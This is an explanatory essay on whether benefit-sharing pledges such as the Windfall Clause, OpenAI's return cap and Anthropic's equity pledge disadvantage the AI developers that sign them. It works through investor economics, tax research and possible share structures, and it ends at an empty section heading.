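# Whether benefit-sharing pledges handicap the AI developers that sign them

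## What the pledges promise and why they might hold a signatory back

A benefit-sharing pledge commits an AI developer to give part of its future gains from AI to people other than its investors. Such pledges respond to the worry that AI could one day do most of the work that people now do for wages, and that the profits could go to the shareholders of one or two companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested such a commitment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed it into a detailed proposal, the Windfall Clause. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have each made pledges of their own design.

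*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies bind themselves to donate a rising share of their profits if those profits ever reach an unprecedented size. It counts annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy, as a windfall. It also raises an objection to its own proposal. When several firms are competing for a windfall, those that have not signed can offer investors a higher return on new money. Investors would then prefer them, and a firm public-spirited enough to sign would be less likely to win. The paper calls this "a valid concern which warrants careful consideration" and concedes that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives. One of its six requirements for any payment schedule is that signatories stay competitive with non-signatories.

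Larks, a former equity analyst, also found the objection credible in a comment on *FHI Report*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that presented the proposal. But Larks added that the pledge makes a public-spirited winner less likely only if public-spirited firms are more likely than others to sign. Even if they aren't, the objection has some force, because a pledge pays out only if the firm that made it wins.

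### Profit shares, return caps and gifts of equity

Under the Windfall Clause, a company pays out a share of each year's profit above a threshold. In an ordinary year, profit stays below the threshold and shareholders give up nothing. When the company does pay, every shareholder bears the cost in proportion to their holding, including those who bought in long after it signed. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay against a variant that would give the money to the chief executive, points out that this group is wide, since almost anyone with an index fund owns a little of Google and Microsoft, and pension funds and insurers may provide the venture capital in private firms.

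O'Keefe and colleagues offer a schedule as an illustration and stress that it is not a firm proposal. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit within the band | Share of total profit owed at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
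| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | about 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | about 47% |

A firm whose profit equals 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, one hundredth of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP), and a fifth of the remaining 1% (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, or a little over 10% of the firm's profit.

No company had come near this when the paper was written. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of GWP, so it would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe even the 1% rate, and the paper found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% rate. Under the forecast the paper uses for the world economy in 2060, the 20% rate would start at yearly profits of $2.68 trillion in 2010 dollars.

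The argument that signatories would stay competitive rests largely on these thresholds. On this argument, a firm that consistently earns more than 1% of GWP is already extremely successful and could still invest enormous sums after paying. This reasonably answers the fear that the clause would deprive a successful firm of the profits it needs. It is a weaker answer to the worry about investors, who decide today based on what they expect to receive later.

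A return cap limits what each investor can receive to a multiple of the sum they put in, and sends the excess elsewhere. OpenAI (2019) adopted one when it set up a for-profit company under its original nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, so someone who put in $10 million would keep the first $1 billion of returns and none of the rest. The company negotiated each cap in advance, applied caps to employees' stakes as well, and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The point at which a cap takes effect depends on how much the investor put in, regardless of the size of the world economy.

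An equity pledge gives away shares, and so a fixed fraction of the company, whatever its profits. If the company issues new shares for the purpose, it immediately dilutes existing owners, meaning that each owns a smaller fraction of the company. For example, if a company with 95 shares issues 5 more to a charity, an investor with 19 shares goes from owning 20% of the company to owning 19%. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a pledge of 5% of the company's shares, provided that stockholders agreed. Each time the company's value climbs by another 50% from a set baseline, the board may choose to add a further 2%. Google made a smaller pledge when it filed to go public in 2004, announcing that its foundation would receive about 1% of its equity and profits.

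O'Keefe and colleagues compare their clause with a fund that would hold shares in AI companies from the start, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. They grant that an immediate stake does not distort what new investors earn. But it costs the signatory more, because an early obligation is more likely to fall due than a late one. Anthropic's design combines features of both. Anyone who buys shares after the announcement knows about the first 5% and can adjust what they pay, while any later additions would dilute those buyers too. A clause could also combine them the other way, with the company owing shares instead of cash once its profits pass a threshold.

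The three pledges can cost the same investor very different amounts. Suppose an investor buys shares at a valuation of $100 billion, and ignore any later sales of shares. If the company reaches $200 billion, an equity pledge of 5% made after the purchase costs the investor 5%, while a 100-fold cap or a Windfall Clause costs nothing. If the company reaches $20 trillion, the equity pledge still costs 5%, but the cap takes half the value of the investor's shares. The clause takes about a tenth of the company's profits if they have reached 2% of GWP. So an investor who expects moderate success should mind the equity pledge most, and one who is betting on extreme success should mind the cap most.

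Founders' personal giving takes nothing from outside investors, because the founders are giving away wealth they already own. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. The company's programme of matching employees' gifts of equity is less clear-cut, because the company itself contributes. Anthropic's figure of roughly 20% of its shares for the "public good" adds these commitments together, so it does not measure what investors have given up.

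Public-purpose governance does not by itself take money from investors. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose, with no limit on investors' returns. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this form allows the board to pursue stockholders' financial interests along with the interests of the people the company affects and the mission in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes public benefit and stockholder returns as compatible in most day-to-day decisions.

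Investors may still worry about the other decisions. OpenAI made its 2019 investors sign an agreement that its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. An investor who turned down those terms might have objected to the charter, the cap or both, so it is hard to treat refusals as evidence about caps alone.

### From a promise to a lost race

A pledge handicaps its signatory if it lowers the signatory's chance of winning the race. For that to happen by way of investors, four things have to be true:

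1. The pledge lowers what investors expect to receive.
2. Investors respond by withholding money or by charging more for it.
3. With less money, the signatory advances more slowly relative to its rivals.
4. The delay makes a non-signatory's victory more likely.

Investors judge a future payment by its present value, which is what it is worth today given the delay and the chance that it never comes due. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 due in 40 years is worth about $2.21 now. If the payment has only a 1% chance of coming due, it is worth about two cents. Using similar arithmetic, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that their clause would have an expected cost of about $650 million for a firm with a 1% chance of an enormous windfall by 2060.

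The pledge might therefore lower expected returns by too little to notice. It might not lower them at all if governments would otherwise have taxed or seized the windfall, or if the pledge earns the company goodwill worth more than it costs. New investors might also escape the cost if the terms favour their shares, which is the aim of the proposal to pay in equity.

But discounting for delay and improbability shrinks the windfall by the same proportion as the donation from it. For an investor who buys the shares mainly for a small chance of an enormous payoff, a pledge can noticeably reduce what those shares are worth, even if the dollar amount is small today.

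Lower expected returns matter because investors will fund a company only if it offers a return comparable to what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. This required return is the company's cost of capital. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short conference version of the proposal, used a figure of about 10% a year for internet software firms. Larks showed how a pledge could push a good project's return below that level. An investment that earns 20% before tax is highly attractive, but a 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the clause would together leave 5%. The example is extreme, because on the illustrative schedule the 50% rate applies only to profits beyond 10% of GWP. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%, just above the cost of capital.

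A pledge can lead investors to demand a larger share of a company without reducing the amount they invest. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion after raising $10 billion. The new investors will want a tenth of it. If a pledge cuts the value left for shareholders to $95 billion, they will want about 10.5%. The company still gets its $10 billion, and the founders and earlier backers bear the cost of the pledge by keeping a smaller share. The signatory's budget shrinks only if those owners refuse to give up that much of the company or the new investors decide not to invest.

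Some investors may not react to a pledge. Larks observed that technology investors tend to ignore dilution, often accepting earnings figures that leave out the cost of paying staff in shares, and that they might ignore a windfall clause too, at least for a while. Another commenter, Ramiro, guessed that accounting rules would class the obligation as too remote to need disclosing. That seems unlikely to keep investors from noticing, since a pledge has to be public to earn any goodwill, and those who follow the news would hear about it anyway. Other investors may like the terms. In 2019, OpenAI's investors included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, and the company described its investors as "mission-aligned".

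Raising less money slows a developer only if lack of money is what limits its progress. OpenAI thought in 2019 that more money would speed up its work, and justified its new structure by the need to spend billions of dollars on computing power, AI supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. But a fundraising shortfall may not delay a company that is waiting for chips its suppliers cannot deliver, or one that funds its research with profits from another business. A pledge could also lower a signatory's costs if researchers accept less pay to work there.

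Whether a delay makes a signatory lose the race depends on how close its rivals are, whether they have signed too, and how much the winner takes. A signatory that is two years ahead can lose a month and still be well ahead. If every serious contender has signed, the winner will be a signatory, so it matters a great deal whether firms have reason to join. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) treats this as a key challenge for the proposal and explores it by adding a clause to a model of competing developers. If several companies end up dividing the market, a signatory that arrives late loses only some of its customers.

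This last defense of the clause is weaker than it looks. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly for a world in which one or a very few firms dominate AI. A firm also loses the most by coming second in such a world, so the objection is strongest in the cases the clause was written for.

A pledge can also affect the race without changing any developer's budget, because it reduces the reward for winning. One hope behind the clause is that developers would race less hard if coming first earned them less and the runner-up received some of the windfall. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the chief executive's version of the clause could have the opposite effect. Both effects work through developers' incentives, so either could occur even if investors never noticed the pledge.

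Finally, even if all four premises are true, the handicap may be too small to matter, because the effect can shrink at every step. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pledge lowers the value of a signatory's new shares by 1%, and existing owners absorb half of that by accepting more dilution, so the company raises 0.5% less than it otherwise would. If progress is proportional to spending, the signatory loses almost two days of progress a year. That loss alone would let a rival one month behind catch up in about 16 years, and a rival two days behind in just over one. A pledge that drove away 30% of the signatory's funding would set it back more than three months a year.

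## How much a pledge costs investors

O'Keefe and colleagues base their estimate of about $650 million on a deliberately simple example. A company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars, and a 99% chance of never earning enough to owe anything. The $5 trillion profit would be a little under 2% of world output, which an OECD forecast puts at $268 trillion in 2060. On the illustrative schedule, the company would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. In the example, the company owes the total of $488.12 billion every year forever.

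To find what those payments are worth today, the paper multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting, starting with the 41 years between 2019 and 2060:

$488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) ≈ $64.93 billion

A 1% chance of bearing that cost comes to $649 million.

The paper describes this as discounting at 10% a year, but the standard way to do that is to divide by 1.1, which is the same as multiplying by about 0.909. The gap is less than a cent in the dollar for one year, but it compounds over four decades:

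$488.12 billion × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + 1/1.1⁴³ + …) ≈ $107.85 billion

The expected cost is then about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

The corrected cost of $1.08 billion covers every payment the signatory might ever make. At a 10% discount rate, it is equivalent to about $108 million a year forever, roughly a quarter of what the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year (about $414 million in 2010 dollars). O'Keefe and colleagues compare the total cost of their clause with Gilead's giving in that single year, and conclude that the clause would cost about 60% more. With the correction, the same comparison puts the clause's cost at 2.6 times Gilead's giving.

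The assumptions matter far more than the slip. The table below varies the date and the probability, while keeping the yearly payment at $488.12 billion and using the standard method.

| First payment due | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| In 41 years | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| In 20 years | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| In 10 years | $21 billion | $207 billion |
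| In 5 years | $33 billion | $333 billion |

A company with a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years bears almost 200 times the cost in the original example. The cost also depends on the discount rate, and at 5% a year it is $13.9 billion in the original example.

The table's figures for the nearer dates are probably too low, because the same profit would be a larger share of a smaller world economy. World output in 2025 was roughly $117 trillion. With output at that level, a company earning $5 trillion in today's dollars would owe about $777 billion a year. But few companies keep an extraordinary profit forever. If the windfall lasted only ten years, the cost would be about 61% of the figures in the table.

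Some technology companies have since passed the first threshold, 0.1% of GWP, which was about $117 billion in 2025. The clause counts profit before income tax, and Apple reported about $133 billion on that basis for its 2025 financial year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $132 billion for 2025 even after tax. Both would have owed a small share of their profit, in Apple's case about $160 million, or 0.12%. The 20% rate would start at $1.17 trillion, almost nine times Apple's profit.

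### When investors are paying for the windfall

Bostrom expected a windfall clause to cost a firm almost nothing, because managers and investors don't ordinarily factor in outcomes as unlikely as a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues argue similarly that the clause applies only to extremely unlikely levels of profit, which "therefore make up very little of signatories' present expected value". That doesn't follow from low probability alone, since a 1% chance of $100 trillion is worth as much, on average, as a certain $1 trillion. The paper's own endnote to that sentence cites research that supports the opposite view, on how unevenly venture capital returns are spread among companies.

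The 2060 example shows the problem. The company's 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year is itself worth only about $11 billion today, and the pledge takes $1.08 billion of it, or just under 10%. An earlier date or a higher probability raises both numbers by the same factor, so the pledge always takes just under 10% of the windfall's value. What matters to an investor is how much of the share price the windfall accounts for:

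percentage fall in the firm's value = percentage of that value that comes from the windfall × fraction of the windfall given away

Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion, both in present value. An investor who cares only about the average will value it at $1.45 trillion. The $10 trillion outcome accounts for $1 trillion of that, or 69%. A clause that takes a tenth of the company's value only in the $10 trillion outcome lowers the valuation by $100 billion, or about 7%.

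If the chance of the large outcome falls to 1%, the developer is worth $595 billion, only 17% of which comes from that outcome, and the same clause lowers the valuation by less than 2%. The clause therefore costs investors little when they buy a company for its ordinary business, and noticeably more when they buy it as a bet on transforming the economy.

Other pledges affect the same developer quite differently. The table shows how much an investor loses by buying at the full price and then becoming subject to the pledge.

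| Pledge | Loss if the large outcome has a 10% chance | Loss if it has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clause taking 10% of the large outcome | 7% | 1.7% |
| Return cap of 5 times the investment | 19% | 12% |
| Return cap of 100 times the investment | 0% | 0% |
| Gift of 5% of the company's shares | 5% | 5% |

Someone who buys shares when the company is worth $1.45 trillion reaches a five-fold cap when it is worth $7.25 trillion. If the company goes on to be worth $10 trillion, they give up the value of their shares above the cap. A 100-fold cap would take effect only at $145 trillion, more than a year of world output, but it can be very costly to an early backer. An investor who bought in at $20 billion reaches it at $2 trillion, and so gives up four-fifths of the value of their shares if the company is worth $10 trillion. Ignoring later dilution, the cap reduces the value today of that investor's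 shares by 55%.

The 19% also understates how far a five-fold cap would push down the price for new investors. The cap is a multiple of what they pay, so paying less makes it take effect sooner. If P is the valuation, in trillions of dollars, at which a new investor breaks even, then:

P = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5P

This gives P = 0.9. The investor would value the company at $0.9 trillion, 38% below the uncapped price.

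Suppose the developer now raises $80 billion, and treat these valuations as including the new money. Without a pledge, the new investors would want 5.5% of the company. They would want 5.9% with the clause, and 8.9% with a five-fold cap on their returns. The clause reduces the earlier owners' combined stake from $1.37 trillion to $1.27 trillion, so they bear the whole $100 billion.

If competition for shares kept the price from adjusting, the new investors would bear part of the cost instead. A buyer who had expected to earn 10% a year for ten years would expect about 9.2% under the clause and 7.7% under the five-fold cap. The buyer might accept the modest loss under the clause to get shares in a sought-after company, but the larger loss under the cap could easily lead them to invest in a rival.

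The clause in this example is much harsher than the 2020 schedule. If a company worth $10 trillion trades at 20 times its yearly profit, it earns $500 billion a year. Under the 2020 schedule, at 2025 world output, it would owe just under $4 billion, or 0.8% of its profit, and the pledge would lower the $1.45 trillion valuation by only about half of 1%. The company would owe a tenth of its profit only if it earned about $2.2 trillion a year, which would make it worth nearly $45 trillion at the same multiple. Because its thresholds are so high, the schedule mainly costs investors who are hoping for a company worth several times more than $10 trillion.

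O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a pledge costs more when a company's prospects are better. They call the project time-sensitive because a firm that sees a clear path to a windfall will be less willing to sign. They also suggest that a firm with better odds might promise a smaller share, since the same promise costs it more in expectation. They point out that signing is mild evidence that a firm does not expect a windfall soon, since managers have a duty to shareholders to avoid expensive promises. If investors take the signature as a sign that management doubts its own chances, signing could hurt the firm in a way not counted in the valuation arithmetic.

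The paper's legal defence of the clause compares it to stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options let him buy shares at their 2005 value, so they had no immediate worth. In 2012 and 2013 he used them to make more than $5.3 billion before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge such a promise by its expected cost when the company makes it, and by that standard the options were reasonable. But people who bought Facebook shares in 2005 were hoping for the kind of success that made the options valuable, so a cost that arises only with that success is still a cost to them.

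### Whether sharing a windfall discourages innovation

A pledge could also weaken a signatory by making its projects less worthwhile. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the clause never takes more than half of an additional dollar of profit, which leaves money for research even at very high profit levels. Larks found this unconvincing because continued investment in some projects does not show that the abandoned ones were unimportant. The example of a 20% return cut to 5% was meant to show how attractive the abandoned projects could be.

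That example depends on the 50% rate, which at 2025 output would start at profits of $11.7 trillion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company earning that much, because even with a generous profit margin of 20%, it would need to take in about half of all the revenue in the world. At the 1% rate, a project that earns 20% before tax would still return 14.8% after tax, compared with 15% without a pledge.

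Larks's argument has more force at the 20% rate. With a 25% corporate tax and a 10% cost of capital, a project without a pledge is worth doing if it earns at least 13.3% before tax. With the pledge, it has to earn 18.2% if the payment comes out of pre-tax profit and isn't tax-deductible. A signatory already collecting a windfall would therefore turn down projects earning between 13.3% and 18.2%, while a non-signatory would go ahead with them. If the payment were fully deductible, the signatory would need only 16.7%. US law capped corporate charitable deductions at 10% of taxable income when the paper appeared, so a large payment might have been only partly deductible.

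A company whose profits are still below the thresholds faces this effect only if the project is likely to pay off after a windfall begins. But Larks noted that a firm could sign while the expected cost was low and later find its incentives much weaker. A chief executive might even sign for the good press at the company's expense.

Larks also drew on a well-known result in tax theory by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd. In their models, taxing investment returns is a poor way to redistribute income in the long run, because the lost investment compounds and leaves everyone poorer. O'Keefe conceded in reply that the clause would discourage innovation somewhat, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

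Some of those benefits have little to do with whether the signatory falls behind. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that less innovation may be acceptable when companies leave the public to bear the harms, and that taxpayers deserve some return because they fund basic research and the training of engineers. Society might therefore want every developer to invest a little less, but this does not help a developer that cuts back while its rivals carry on.

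A signatory's managers may also have different incentives from its investors. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* describes a variant in which the chief executive controls the donations. Managers would go from spending perhaps a few percent of profits as they wish to directing the distribution of perhaps half. This could make the chief executive more eager to win the AI race, even though outside investors would have less to gain.

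### What research on taxing success adds

Nobody has observed a company paying out under a windfall clause, so the closest evidence comes from taxes. In that research, a tax's effect depends on whether it offsets losses as well as taking a share of gains. *Tax Policy and Entrepreneurial Entry* (2000) explains that a proportional tax that fully compensates for losses does not affect whether someone indifferent to risk starts a business. A progressive tax that only partly compensates for losses can discourage that person from starting one.

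Suppose a venture costs $100 and has an even chance of returning $250 or nothing. Its average profit is $25. A 20% tax that also refunds 20% of losses reduces the average profit to $20, so the venture is still worth starting. A 20% tax on gains alone reduces it to $10, and if the tax rate is above one third, the venture loses money on average. A windfall clause or a return cap resembles the tax on gains alone, because the charity that would receive part of the gains does not reimburse investors for losses.

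Gentry and Hubbard (2005), in *"Success Taxes," Entrepreneurial Entry, and Innovation*, measured how people respond to this kind of tax. They used 53,151 observations of employees from a long-running survey of American households. In about 3% of these, the person became self-employed the following year. For each person, they estimated how much higher the marginal tax rate would be if a new business did well than if it did badly. The good outcomes ranged from a 25% rise in income to a tripling, and the bad ones from a 10% to a 75% fall.

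When the gap between the tax rates on success and failure was five percentage points narrower, entry into self-employment was about 25% higher, after controlling for income, education, family circumstances and the level of tax. The extra tax on success had roughly twice the effect of the lower tax on failure. People in technical occupations and industries responded about as strongly as everyone else. Those who moved into innovative industries seemed to be an exception, but the evidence is weak because the data cannot show who would have made the same move under a different tax.

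These large effects suggest that people notice a charge that falls only on success, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a charge on a distant windfall. Most of the successes the study allowed for were rises of 25% or 50% in a person's earnings, and the 2020 clause would not apply to successes of that kind. A gift of shares or a low return cap is closer to what Gentry and Hubbard studied, since either can cost investors money after ordinary success.

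*Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about rare, enormous payoffs. It links US patent records to the tax returns of 1.2 million inventors and finds that the best-paid 1% received more than 22% of all inventors' income. It then models a choice between a fixed-wage job and a career in invention, where a few people make fortunes. The model weights inventions by quality, so one important invention can count for more than many minor ones.

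If people know how talented they are when they choose, a tax mostly drives away the least productive inventors. With payoffs as unequal as the real ones, the amount of innovation that remains under a tax rate t is proportional to:

(1 − t)^0.26

In the model, a 40% tax almost halves the number of inventors but cuts innovation by only 12.5%, because the most productive inventors stay. Even after tax, they earn far more than they could elsewhere. By the same formula, a 10% tax would cut innovation by less than 3%.

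The results change if success is mostly luck. A 40% tax then lowers innovation by 9.4% if inventors dislike risk. Bell and colleagues give the example of an inventor who will make either nothing or $10 million. Cutting the prize to $9 million hardly affects the decision to innovate, because the tenth million adds little to the life of someone who already has nine. But if inventors are indifferent to risk, and value the tenth million as much as the first, the same tax lowers innovation by 70.5%.

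Institutional investors are closer to this second group. A large pension fund with a small stake in a developer can use the last million dollars of a windfall as well as the first, because it has many pensions to pay. It also doesn't get the enjoyment that might keep an inventor working for a smaller reward. O'Keefe and colleagues supported their case with a remark about taxing highly paid individuals, and Larks similarly objected that companies care much less than people do about fame or love of the work. The reassuring results therefore apply better to founders and researchers than to the funds that supply most of the money.

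Investors who spread their money across many companies still face the problem of unshared losses. Suppose a venture fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $200 million, leaving the fund with a gain of $100 million. If the successful company had pledged 10% of its value, the fund would receive $20 million less, which is 20% of its overall gain. The share is higher than 10% because the pledge applies to the full $200 million, with no deduction for the $100 million the fund invested across all ten companies.

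Even so, the 70.5% figure would be a poor forecast of how much investment a pledge drives away. The figure is for a 40% tax on everything an inventor earns, whereas the 2020 schedule takes nothing from ordinary profits and only about 18% of total profit even when profits reach 10% of gross world product. Investors can also ask for a lower price, while an inventor can only accept the tax or choose another career. Marginal Revolution's *Do tax cuts produce more Einsteins?* (2019) likewise stresses that the key decision in the model is whether to enter the field.

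Bell and colleagues also caution that their figures are predictions from a model, that taxes may affect companies in other ways, and that most studies of firms find significant effects from financial incentives for research. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Do Taxes Affect Entrepreneurship, Innovation, and Productivity?* reports a finding by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues that each additional percentage point on the average personal tax rate led to 6% to 10% fewer patents and citations, and that corporate taxes also had negative effects. Those taxes applied to ordinary earnings every year. A pledge that works the same way, such as a large gift of shares, should worry investors more than one that takes effect only at profits no company has ever made.

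## Whether the terms can spare new investors the cost

A company that signs a pledge could avoid much of the handicap if the pledge didn't reduce new investors' returns, because the company still needs to attract their money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the beneficiaries in shares instead of cash. The company could then sell new investors preferred shares, which would give them a better claim to the windfall than the beneficiaries have.

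The beneficiaries would start with rights to shares that take effect only after a windfall. These could be warrants, which let the holder buy new shares from the company at a price set in advance. EBSCO's *Warrants and Convertibles* notes that warrants can expire worthless if the stock does badly. The rights could instead come from contingent convertible bonds, which are loans to the company that turn into shares only after a specified event. These would convert when the company earned a windfall, unlike the ones banks issue, which convert when the bank is in trouble.

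Directors of a Delaware company must seek the best available price when they hand over control of it. The new preferred shares would avoid triggering that duty because they would carry no votes. The company might have to amend its charter to create them.

A right to receive shares has value even before it converts. Cleary Gottlieb's *The State of the Convertible Bond Market* explains that investors in convertible bonds accept less interest because they can gain if the share price rises. That market is worth about $300 billion, and AI-linked businesses such as data centres and power systems accounted for about 20% of new issues in 2025. If a company could borrow $1 billion at 6% with ordinary bonds or at 2% with convertible ones, lenders who chose the convertible bonds would give up $40 million a year in interest for the right to convert. A right that depends on a windfall should be worth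 much less, but a company that gives one to a charity doesn't get a cheaper loan in return.

### Shares instead of cash

Larks found the proposal confusing and replied to several things it might mean. If the idea was to pay in stock, Larks thought it would make little difference, because a company can easily convert one kind of payment into the other. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes $1 billion in shares can spend that amount buying other shares back.

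For example, a company worth $100 billion with a billion shares has a share price of $100. If it pays out $1 billion in cash, it is worth $99 billion, or $99 a share. If it pays the $1 billion in new shares instead, it is still worth $100 billion but has about 10.1 million more shares, so the price also falls to $99.

This works when the company owes a fixed value. O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a version in which it owes a fixed number of shares once its profits or market value pass a threshold. Holders of those shares would receive part of all later profits, including those from ordinary years, whereas a cash clause costs nothing once profits fall back below the threshold. The shares could therefore cost more than the cash clause if the windfall is brief.

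Paying in shares does have a practical advantage if the obligation depends on market value. O'Keefe and colleagues find basing it on market value promising because companies would struggle to push that value down without upsetting shareholders. They also point out that a company could then owe payment before it had any profits, and such a company could issue shares more easily than find cash. But share prices tend to rise before profits arrive, so investors would also have to expect the obligation sooner.

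### Ranking ahead of the beneficiaries

Preferred shareholders usually have a right to be paid before ordinary shareholders. Larks objected that this priority matters mainly in bankruptcy, when a signatory would have no windfall to share.

Suppose investors pay $10 billion for preferred shares that entitle them to the first $10 billion if someone buys the company. If it sells for $8 billion, they receive all of it. If it becomes worth $10 trillion, their return depends mostly on what fraction of the company they own. The pledge reduces the value of that fraction only in the second case, so the right to be paid first does little to protect them from it.

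A minor exception is a company that earns a windfall one year and collapses before paying what it owes. Under a cash clause, the beneficiaries would then be creditors with a claim ahead of every shareholder, so investors would be better off if the clause paid in shares instead.

O'Keefe and colleagues may have meant a stronger kind of priority, since they wrote of a superior claim to windfall profits. A company could promise new investors the same profits they would have received without a pledge. That would protect them, but only at someone else's expense. The table shows the possibilities for a company with 80 old shares and 20 new ones that earns $1,000 billion and has pledged a tenth of its profits.

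| Terms | New investors | Earlier shareholders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares contribute | $180 billion | $720 billion | $100 billion |
| New shares are exempt and the pledge shrinks | $200 billion | $720 billion | $80 billion |
| New shares are exempt and the pledge stays the same | $200 billion | $700 billion | $100 billion |

Larks's underlying argument was that an investment is worth the present value of the cash it will produce. If a clause gives the public a fixed amount of that cash, rearranging the company's shares cannot restore it. The terms can only determine which owners lose it, or reduce what the public receives.

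### Exempting new shares

Larks agreed that a pledge covering only the profits of existing shares would avoid most of the difficulty in raising money. Under such a pledge, if a company with 80 shares signs and then issues 10 more, the maximum rate on its profits falls from 50% to 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%.

A pledge that covers only the original shares weakens as a growing company issues new ones. Larks imagined founders who sign the clause and then raise several rounds of venture capital. If each round sells a fifth of the company, the original shares make up only a third of it after five rounds, and the 50% rate falls to about 16%. The founders also pay themselves and their staff in new shares. By the time the company goes public, the original shares might be 1% of the total, which would reduce the rate to 0.5%. The company could then sell more new shares and use the money to buy back the remaining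 original ones, leaving nothing for the pledge to apply to.

If the company sells its new shares at a fair price, the public's claim may be worth as much as before, because the smaller percentage applies to a richer company. But a pledge meant to spread the gains from a transformed economy has largely failed if it covers half a percent of them. Buying back the original shares is worse, because the company pays the shareholders who carried the obligation and the public gets nothing.

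The company could instead keep the pledge at its original size and charge all of it to the original shares. If the pledge is a tenth of total profits and the original shares are a third of the company, their owners lose about 30% of their profits to it. Once the original shares fall below a tenth of the company, their profits can no longer cover the pledge, and the company has to break its promise to either the public or its newer investors.

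Larks warned that new investors would worry about a management team that had treated its earlier backers badly, since it might do the same to them.

### Shares set aside at signing

O'Keefe replied to Larks that, judging by feedback received after the report, the best option was probably to issue very junior shares at signing and hold them in trust. Very junior shares would pay out only after the company's other owners had received a great deal, so they would have little value at first. The company could not retire the shares unless the trustees agreed to sell, which deals with the buyback problem. This design can also fix the beneficiaries in advance, and *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* lists a special class of nonvoting shares among the ways to do so. It recommends that managers' pay not depend on what that class receives.

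The shares are cheap only if a windfall is unlikely. In the earlier example of a developer with a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion, a trust's claim on a tenth of that outcome would already be worth $100 billion. Later buyers will pay less for the other shares because of that claim, so the people who held shares at signing bear the cost, including any employees with stock.

Employees hired after the pledge can also bear some of the cost. An offer of 1,000 shares is worth less to a recruit than it would be without the pledge. The recruit may ask for more shares, which dilutes the existing owners, or accept what amounts to lower pay. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research suggesting that shareholders bear most of the burden of corporate taxes and workers bear some, and they call for economists to study whether the clause would burden workers unfairly.

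Even if the people who held shares at signing bear the initial cost, the pledge could still make later fundraising less attractive. That depends on a detail missing from O'Keefe's brief reply, which is whether the trust would own a fixed number of shares or a fixed percentage of the company. Suppose a company worth $100 billion gives a trust 5% of its shares and later raises $25 billion from new investors at a fair price. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the trust's shares as ordinary ones. After the fundraising, each group's holding would be worth:

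| Terms | New investors | Trust | Earlier shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $25 billion | $0 | $100 billion |
| Trust owns a fixed number of shares | $25 billion | $5 billion | $95 billion |
| Trust always owns 5% | $25 billion | $6.25 billion | $93.75 billion |

If the trust holds a fixed number of shares, new investment dilutes its stake like any other owner's, and it ends up with 4% of a company worth $125 billion. The earlier shareholders lost $5 billion at signing but lose nothing more when the company raises money. Each share is worth 5% less than it would have been without the pledge, so the company has to issue more shares for each dollar it raises. But raising money is still as worthwhile for its owners as it was before the pledge.

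If the trust always owns 5%, it also receives 5% of the new money, or $1.25 billion, without contributing anything. The earlier shareholders pay for this, so they gain from a fundraising round only if every dollar raised adds more than about $1.05 to the value of the company. A company might therefore turn down money it could have put to good use, which is the kind of handicap predicted in the objection.

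The Windfall Clause's schedule works like a fixed percentage because its rates don't change when the company sells more shares. At the 2020 rates and thresholds, the charge on each new dollar invested would be very small unless investors were counting on a windfall. Pledging a fixed number of shares instead would remove the charge, but the public's percentage would fall as the company raised more money.

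### Pledges by founders

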